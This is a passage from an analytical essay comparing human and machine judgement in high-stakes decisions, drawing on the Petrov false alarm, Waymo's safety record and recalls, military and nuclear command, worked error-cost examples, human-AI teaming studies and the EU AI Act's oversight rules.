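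Management also failed. Hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, according to Wong and colleagues. Neither 2026 study measured whether the alerts save lives.

### The false alarm of 1983

People who defend human judgement against machines often cite Stanislav Petrov. He was the officer on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983, when the computers reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. They soon reported four more. Petrov had a few minutes to report whether the attack was real, and he told his superiors it was a false alarm.

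In interviews after the Cold War, Petrov said the small number of missiles had made him suspicious. He expected a real American attack to use hundreds of missiles at once, because a handful would leave the Soviet Union able to strike back. He also didn't fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar had picked up nothing to support the warning. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the heat of rocket engines.

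Bayes' rule shows how much difference Petrov's idea of an attack could make. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm})}{P(\text{no attack} \mid \text{alarm})} = \frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{no attack})} \times \frac{P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{attack})}{P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{no attack})}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of an attack that night were 1 to 10,000, and that without an attack, the chance of an alarm reporting exactly five missiles was 1 in 1,000. If an attack were certain to produce this alarm, the alarm would raise the odds of an attack to 1 to 10. If only one attack in 100 would produce it, the odds would be 1 to 1,000. The satellite data are the same in both calculations. The odds differ because of a belief about how governments start nuclear wars, which the warning system did not measure.

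Petrov reached his conclusion without knowing about the sunlight, because the report didn't fit what he knew about war. Smith would similarly doubt his eyes if a coffee cup seemed to jump into the air. Petrov's decision is a good example of the judgement that Smith thinks machines lack. But the warning system applied tests that engineers had written to signals from satellites. It didn't use machine learning, so its failure is no evidence about what a system can learn from data. It failed mainly because its designers had not guarded against false signals from sunlight.

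Petrov's one good decision is also weak evidence about human judgement in general. He later said that he had been far from certain. His theory could have been wrong, because Soviet planners took seriously the possibility of a small first strike aimed at the country's leadership. People remember Petrov because he was right, and another officer with an equally plausible theory might have reported an attack.

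Five years later, human judgement failed in a similar situation. In July 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, which they had mistaken for an attacking fighter, and killed all 290 people on board. Some of the crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's computer had correctly recorded that it was climbing. Their expectation of an attack seems to have shaped how they read the data. Petrov had also relied on an expectation, which happened to be right.

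### Waymo's average and its exceptions

Establishing whether people or machines make more mistakes takes a large number of comparable decisions rather than individual cases, and driving provides them. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles. It uses police reports and state mileage records to estimate how often people crash. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians, 96 per cent fewer crashes at intersections and 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries than human drivers.

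Waymo has an interest in these results, but IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports that the institute found 76 per cent fewer crashes than for human drivers in Phoenix, 71 per cent fewer in Los Angeles and 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco. Differences in what gets reported to the police may have affected the San Francisco figure. The comparison also relies on Waymo's own mileage figures, because companies have to report crashes but not mileage.

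By March 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles. EVwire reports Waymo's claim that they had been in 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have been, or 45 fewer. That works out to about three such crashes instead of 48. The difference is too large to be luck, but three crashes are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

In the autumn of 2025 the same cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes Waymo's explanation that it had designed the software not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A car that had stopped for a school bus could therefore drive on to get out of its way. The software had the category "school bus", but it attached the wrong purpose to the situation. The flashing lights are meant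 to make other cars wait, because children may be crossing.

Waymo's problem was harder to fix than Uber's. According to BGR, the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 school-bus violations, at least five of them after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. In November 2026, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported a new federal inquiry into the school-bus violations, most of which had happened after the update.

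In April 2026 an empty Waymo taxi drove into floodwater in San Antonio, and the current swept it into a creek (WPXI, *Recall alert*, 2026). The software could detect standing water on faster roads and slow down for it, but it might not stop completely, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. Out-of-distribution detection alone would therefore not have prevented this kind of failure. Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its cars for a software change.

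Waymo issued another recall in June after its cars entered closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026). The company kept its cars off freeways while it worked on the problem. The cars drove into closed lanes again that autumn, and California barred them from its freeways in November.

A second recall in November concerned a crash similar to the one in Tempe. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a police officer directing traffic by hand signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. Uber's software had lost track of where Herzberg had been. Waymo's apparently stopped acting on the officer's signal once it no longer detected the officer, whereas most drivers would assume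 the officer was still there.

People make some of these mistakes too. Every year drivers drown trying to cross flooded roads, and many pass stopped school buses. They also react slowly, get tired and look at their phones, which causes a large share of ordinary crashes. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said that the car detected the child immediately and braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph, and that an attentive person would have hit the child harder. Federal agencies are still investigating, but machines should be good at reacting quickly to sudden obstacles.

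A machine can therefore be much safer on average and much worse in rare situations. Suppose that one mile in 1,000 involves something unusual, such as a flood or a police officer directing traffic. With invented crash rates per million miles, the result might look like this:

| Driver | Ordinary miles | Unusual miles | All miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4 | 20 | 4.02 |
| Machine | 0.8 | 200 | 1.00 |

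The machine has 75 per cent fewer crashes than a person overall, but is ten times as likely to crash in unusual conditions. Those conditions are so rare that they hardly affect its average. If they made up 1 per cent of miles, perhaps because the company expanded to a city with frequent floods, the machine would have only about 33 per cent fewer crashes. Above about 1.75 per cent, it would crash more often than a person.

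Waymo's average therefore applies only to roughly the mix of roads and weather its cars have driven in. The company influences that mix when it suspends service during floods or keeps its cars off freeways. This is sensible and improves the safety record, but people are making a decision that the cars couldn't make themselves.

Machine errors are also more likely than human errors to happen together. Drivers who come across a flooded road each make their own decision, and some will turn back. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same conditions, which is why Waymo's recalls cover its whole fleet. But shared software also means that one successful update can correct every car, whereas people rarely learn from a stranger's crash.

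In the example, the best arrangement would have the machine drive the ordinary miles and an alert person drive the unusual ones, reducing the rate from 1.00 to 0.82 crashes per million miles. But the car would have to recognise an unusual mile in time to hand over control, and the person would have to be paying attention after hundreds of miles with nothing to do. Uber relied on this kind of arrangement in Tempe, where the software gave its first alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

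## What each view implies for high-stakes use

The three views lead to different advice about using machines where mistakes could do serious harm. If machines can't go beyond their data, people should make every decision that may need a new hypothesis. If machines can't frame the world for themselves, they can still work within a frame as long as someone else takes responsibility for it. If people and machines share the same limits, neither should be trusted without a good record, and both need outside checks.

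Military command is a hard test of this advice because mistakes can kill people, data on past wars are scarce, and the enemy tries to be unpredictable.

### Abduction in command

Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, draw the strictest conclusion. They argue that war demands abduction, while machine learning relies on induction, which can't replace it. More data or computing power would therefore not make AI much more useful for command decisions, whether in a single battle or a whole war.

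If enemy tanks leave a town, a program trained on past battles might predict a retreat, because tanks that left towns in those battles were usually retreating. A commander might suspect a trap and ask what else should be true if this were one.

This argument is weakest where it infers how a system reasons from how it learns. Developers trained GPT-6 Astra by induction in the same sense, fitting it to examples and rewards, yet it proved new theorems, which takes deduction. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, it also guessed at hidden rules and tested its guesses, which is abduction on a small scale. Hunter and Bowen wrote before these results, and their claim is about "narrow AI". No opponent tried to mislead Astra in those games, so its success there doesn't show that it could command an army.

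In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, James Johnson (2022) makes a related argument that depends less on the names of the logics. He starts from the US Air Force colonel John Boyd, who described decision-making as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Orienting means making sense of what one observes, using experience, culture and new information. Johnson considers it the most important step because it shapes what people notice and which actions they consider, and he argues that machine learning can't do it. He accepts that automation usually helps when the information is good and the judgement fairly predictable. In war, however, the information is often sparse or false, and the enemy reacts to whatever a commander does.

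These are good reasons to expect machines to do badly, but they apply to people too. Johnson admits that human decisions in war are far from perfect and says only that experience, emotion and culture give people "a sporting chance". That is too weak to support his conclusion that AI can't effectively or safely even complement human judgement in command, because people who forecast poorly can still benefit from a second opinion.

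Johnson's warning about where to draw the line is more persuasive. He argues that restricting AI to minor tactical decisions might not limit the danger, because small actions can have large strategic effects. Herbert Lin, who writes on nuclear policy, gives the example of an AI system with authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If the enemy's nuclear forces use the same satellites, the enemy may think a nuclear attack is coming.

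### Sharing the work of abduction

In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College Press monograph, Pfaff (2026) agrees that command needs abduction but thinks machines can help with it. In his example, a program flags a group of armoured vehicles as unusual because they are too spread out for defence and too irregular for an attack. Soldiers suggest that the vehicles may be a feint or may be protecting something valuable, such as air defences. They then have the program look for radio signals and supply movements that would fit either explanation, and it revises its assessment as reports arrive.

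The program and the people on this team share the abduction. The program detects the surprise, people propose most of the explanations, and both look for evidence. This arrangement fits the view that reasoners can extend each other's limits, and it doesn't require deciding whether a program alone could have thought of the feint.

Pfaff then asks when commanders should trust such a team. If a program labels a vehicle as a tank, someone can check the picture, so the program's record of success is informative. Nobody can check a plan this way before using it, and the outcome may not show whether the plan was good, since the best available plan can fail and a bad one can succeed by luck. Even a good record was built under conditions that the enemy may change.

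He therefore proposes to judge how well the whole arrangement of people and machines fits its surroundings, in three ways. Representational fit covers whether the picture of the battlefield is accurate, shows its own uncertainty and brings out anomalies. Inferential fit covers whether the hypotheses explain the evidence, agree with what else is known and give enough support for action. Adaptive fit covers the resulting decisions and whether feedback from them improves later ones.

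Some of these qualities are easier to measure than others. For anomalies, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are real anomalies) and recall (the share of real anomalies that the program flags). If a program flags 20 formations, and eight of them are among the ten real anomalies, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 + 0.8} \approx 0.53$$

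The score gives precision and recall equal weight, though missing a hidden missile battery may do far more harm than investigating a harmless convoy. Calculating recall also requires knowing how many anomalies the program missed. Planners know this in an exercise they designed, but they may never find out in a war.

A more serious problem is that the measures of inferential fit could penalise good but unusual judgements, because people would score each hypothesis partly by how well it agrees with doctrine. Pfaff's example of an unusual judgement is Ulysses Grant's campaign against Vicksburg in 1863. Grant left his supply lines behind and crossed the Mississippi without a protected way back, against accepted principles and despite the doubts of his subordinate William Sherman. The plan worked, but it would have scored badly for agreement with doctrine. Pfaff also wants a system's recommendations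 to match the decision-maker's expectations to some degree, which could favour a program that confirms what commanders already think.

The categories are another weak point. Pfaff describes military data platforms that use a common ontology, in which each person, place or thing has a record that collects every report about it. This lets units combine what they know, but it can also spread a bad assumption to all of them. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones hidden in ordinary lorries. A program that classified vehicles would have correctly labelled them as lorries, but it would also have needed to treat a lorry as a possible launcher, which Russian officers apparently hadn't done either.

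Pfaff's measures include checking whether a system tracks the right variables, though he gives no procedure for discovering a missing one. His main remedy is feedback, since a frame that no longer fits will eventually lead to decisions that turn out badly. In war, as in the turkey's case, that feedback may come too late.

### Nuclear command

Feedback does not help with a decision to launch nuclear weapons, because there may be no chance to learn from a mistake. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) proposes five principles for using AI in this field. Lin writes that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide on a launch, so most of his advice concerns the systems that inform the decision or support nuclear forces.

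Lin's first principle is that humans remain the most important part of nuclear command. The United States, Britain and France have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but he thinks these promises are too vague. Suppose an automated system processes all the satellite and radar data and gives a president a confident recommendation to launch. The president would still make the decision, but would have no other information to base it on. People also tend to defer to computers (automation bias). Stanislav Petrov could doubt the false alarm of 1983 partly because he had reasons that didn't come from the warning system.

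Lin illustrates the danger with another false alarm. In November 1979 a training tape that simulated an attack somehow got into a working computer of the US warning system. Lin argues that because the simulation was realistic, an AI system combining the sensor data would almost certainly have taken it for a real attack. Recognising the mistake required looking beyond those data.

The example is a stronger argument for independent checks than for relying on people. American officers discovered the error by contacting the radar and satellite stations directly, and the stations had detected no missiles. A program with its own connection to the stations could have made the same comparison if its designers had considered that the main data feed might be false. People didn't need to be told this in advance, which is an advantage in a situation nobody has planned for.

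The second principle is to judge AI together with a country's nuclear forces and plans. Missiles in fixed silos are vulnerable, so a country may plan to launch them as soon as it detects an attack. Lin notes that giving up these missiles would make a false alarm less dangerous, because nobody would have to launch before finding out whether the attack was real. This would help even though the warning system would be no more accurate.

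Lin doubts that countries can rely on treaties to limit military AI, since inspectors can't easily tell what a computer is doing. His fourth principle is therefore that each country should restrict its own uses. He lists six conditions that make a use less risky. Applied to two possible uses, they give roughly these answers:

| Condition | Predicting which parts will fail | Judging whether an attack has begun |
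|---|---|---|
| Mistakes do little harm | usually | no |
| Companies already do something similar | yes | no |
| People have time to review the output | yes | a few minutes at most |
| Someone can check the output against the facts | yes, by inspecting the part | rarely, since there are no real attacks to test it on |
| The rest of the system works without the AI | yes | depends on the design |
| Someone can limit the damage from a failure | yes | only before a launch |

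Lin says a use makes more sense the more of these conditions it meets, though he also says the conditions have no common scale. Counting them can therefore mislead. A system that met five conditions but could start a nuclear war by mistake would still be unacceptable to most people.

Lin's last principle is that AI can also strengthen human control. It could recognise authorised staff by the way they walk, for example, or flag personal problems that make someone unsuitable to work with nuclear weapons. Judging someone's suitability is harder than checking their identity, so Lin's own conditions call for more caution there, and he would have people review anything the system flagged.

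### Rules for dividing the work

Outside nuclear command, people have proposed several general rules for deciding what to leave to machines.

One approach is to divide the work by type of problem. Pfaff uses the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles and mysteries. A puzzle, such as identifying a vehicle, has a right answer that more data can help to find. A mystery, such as what an enemy intends, may remain unsolved even with more data. Machines would handle the puzzles and people would handle the mysteries. This is similar to Felin and Sako's view, which would leave prediction to AI and new theories to people.

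The rule is useful as long as people don't confuse mysteries with hard problems. Erdős's conjectures were extremely hard, but they were puzzles because a proof checker could recognise a solution. Diagnosing sepsis is less of a puzzle than it looks, because doctors disagree about what counts as a case. A problem can also change type without warning, as identifying lorries did when somebody hid drones in one.

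Another rule is to use a system only in conditions where someone has tested it. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) recommend this for systems that advise commanders. They point out that models of shopping and traffic began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits, and that a program trained to spot flooded buildings in Houston might do badly in Germany. They are wary of chatbots designed to identify units, analyse intelligence, suggest plans and send orders to vehicles, because users will use them for tasks that nobody has tested.

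An experiment at the US Army War College shows why testing each task matters. Language models in the experiment lacked reliable calculation, real geographical reasoning and dependable long-term memory, according to Military Strategy Magazine. Pfaff adds that without tools for calculation, a planning program's estimate of how fast troops can move across the terrain would be a guess. These are weaknesses of particular systems, and developers can address some of them by connecting a model to a route planner, though the combined system would need its own tests.

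Restricting use to tested conditions makes sense for anyone who believes the reach claim or is unsure about it. It works best where the user controls the conditions, as Waymo does when it keeps its cars off freeways. A commander has much less control, since the enemy has every reason to create untested conditions. Probasco and colleagues also note that few combat models, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. A strict version of the rule would exclude many older tools that commanders already use.

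A third approach is to delegate where performance can be measured. In their introduction to the *Strategy Science* issue on AI and strategy, Csaszar and colleagues (2026) distinguish the kind of reasoning a task needs from the freedom an organisation gives AI to do it. They expect AI to enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure, even if people do the deeper reasoning elsewhere. They describe four levels of freedom:

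| Level | What AI does in a company | A comparable job in a military headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Informational support | summarises news about competitors | summarises intelligence reports |
| Tactical recommender | suggests options within limits that people set | suggests routes for an advance |
| Bounded operator | makes repeated decisions, such as prices, under fixed rules | reorders fuel and spare parts within a budget |
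| Strategic executive | proposes or makes major commitments | plans or orders a campaign |

A system should move up this ladder when its decisions produce frequent feedback, its mistakes have limited or reversible effects, people can state the goal clearly, and someone is answerable for the result. Reordering spare parts can meet all four conditions, whereas planning a campaign fails at least the first two, and its goal is often politically disputed.

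Under this rule, people can give a system more freedom when it performs well, however it works, so they don't have to settle whether machines can conceive of anything new. But Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target. The measure may also be wrong from the start, as it was for Epic's first sepsis model.

### Ten thousand cases

As with Waymo's cars, a good average can hide poor results in unfamiliar cases. Suppose a hospital or a headquarters has 10,000 cases to decide, of which 1 per cent are unfamiliar. A machine gets 1 per cent of the familiar cases and 60 per cent of the unfamiliar ones wrong. For people, the figures are 3 per cent and 30 per cent. The numbers of errors are then

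$$\text{machine:}\quad 9{,}900 \times 0.01 + 100 \times 0.60 = 99 + 60 = 159$$

$$\text{people:}\quad 9{,}900 \times 0.03 + 100 \times 0.30 = 297 + 30 = 327$$

The machine makes fewer than half as many errors as people. But errors may do the most harm in unfamiliar cases, as when a hospital fails to notice a new infectious disease. If an error on an unfamiliar case does ten times as much harm as one on a familiar case, the machine's total harm is 99 + 600 = 699 and the people's is 297 + 300 = 597, so people are the better choice.

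The result depends on the ten. If an unfamiliar error costs $w$ times as much as a familiar one, people are better only when

$$297 + 30w < 99 + 60w, \qquad \text{that is, when } w > 6.6$$

With $w = 10$, the machine is better if unfamiliar cases make up less than about 0.66 per cent of the total. Organisations seldom know either number well, and they can't estimate the share of unfamiliar cases from an archive that doesn't contain them.

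Passing unfamiliar cases to people combines the advantages of both. If the machine could recognise every such case, the cost would fall to 99 + 300 = 399. No real detector is perfect, so the table also includes one that flags 95 per cent of unfamiliar cases and 5 per cent of familiar ones, and another that flags only half of the unfamiliar cases:

| Who decides | Errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 159 | 699 |
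| People | 327 | 597 |
| Machine, with perfect referral | 129 | 399 |
| Machine, with 95% of unfamiliar cases referred | about 140 | about 424 |
| Machine, with 50% of unfamiliar cases referred | about 154 | about 559 |

Referral is therefore useful even with a mediocre detector. If the detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of familiar cases, it needs to catch only about 37 per cent of unfamiliar ones for referral to beat people working alone. With the better detector, people would have to review 590 cases instead of 10,000.

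These costs assume that people judge the referred cases as well as they would without the machine. If they instead accepted the machine's answer without checking in half of the unfamiliar cases, their error rate across all unfamiliar cases would rise from 30 to 45 per cent, and even perfect referral would cost 549. If they always accepted it, the cost would return to 699, and the hospital would gain nothing from paying reviewers.

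### How well people and machines work together

Experiments suggest that this is a serious risk. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall came mainly from tasks that involved choosing among options, while tasks such as writing showed signs of gains.

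The result also depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. Adding the AI tended to help when people were better. When the AI was better, adding people tended to make results worse, probably because they overruled correct answers or couldn't tell which answers to accept. In the invented example, the machine is better on familiar cases and people are better on unfamiliar ones, so a person who reviewed every case could do harm in the 9,900 familiar ones.

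This is evidence against adding a human reviewer to every decision, but it is less informative about referral. In most of the experiments, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final choice. Very few divided the cases or tasks between the two in advance. The experiments also predate mid-2023, so most used much weaker systems than those available now.

A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening divided scans by risk. A program scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, whereas two radiologists normally read every scan. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that, in this trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women under the new arrangement and 5.0 under the usual one, with 44 per cent fewer readings. The result supports dividing cases by risk, though a radiologist still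 read every scan. Breast cancer is also a familiar disease, so the trial didn't test how the arrangement would work with an unfamiliar one.

The introduction by Csaszar and colleagues describes a 2026 experiment by Kanis and colleagues on strategic decisions under time pressure. Access to a language model led people to consider more factors, but in less depth, and didn't improve their foresight. Commanders often work under similar pressure, so giving them more possibilities to consider may not improve their decisions.

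People may also lose the skills that make them useful as a safeguard. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Before they had AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. After its introduction, the figure was 22.4 per cent for colonoscopies they did without it. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have caused part of the fall. But the finding fits an argument Pfaff cites that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention and fall out of practice.

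The advice to leave unfamiliar cases to people has a weakness, whichever view it comes from. People may be better at such cases today because they have dealt with thousands of ordinary ones. If machines take over the ordinary cases, an organisation will have to preserve that experience some other way, for instance by having people decide a random sample of cases before they see the machine's answer. The sample would also show whether people are still better at the cases the machine passes to them.

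### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of this advice into legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help select job applicants or decide which emergency patients to treat first. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, including military command.

Under Article 10, developers must train and test high-risk systems on data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. The data must also fit the place and setting where people will use the system. Developers have to look for biases and gaps in the data and state their assumptions about what the data measure.

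Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it behaves strangely, guard against automation bias, reject its output and stop it. This goes further than putting a human in the loop, and it answers part of Lin's complaint about vague promises. But being able to reject an answer is of little use to someone who has no independent information or no time to look for it.

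These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law that came into force on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

The two articles cover data and oversight in much more detail than categories. The 2019 hospital program could have had perfectly representative data for its three labels, since no COVID-19 scans existed yet. A doctor could have rejected its answer, but neither article expressly requires the program to offer "none of these", or anyone to review the list of labels when doctors keep rejecting its answers. The duty to state assumptions comes closest to such a requirement, because a developer might have to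 record the assumption that every patient has one of the listed conditions. The Act also requires developers to monitor their systems after sale, which could reveal that the assumption was false if someone records the rejected answers and looks for patterns.
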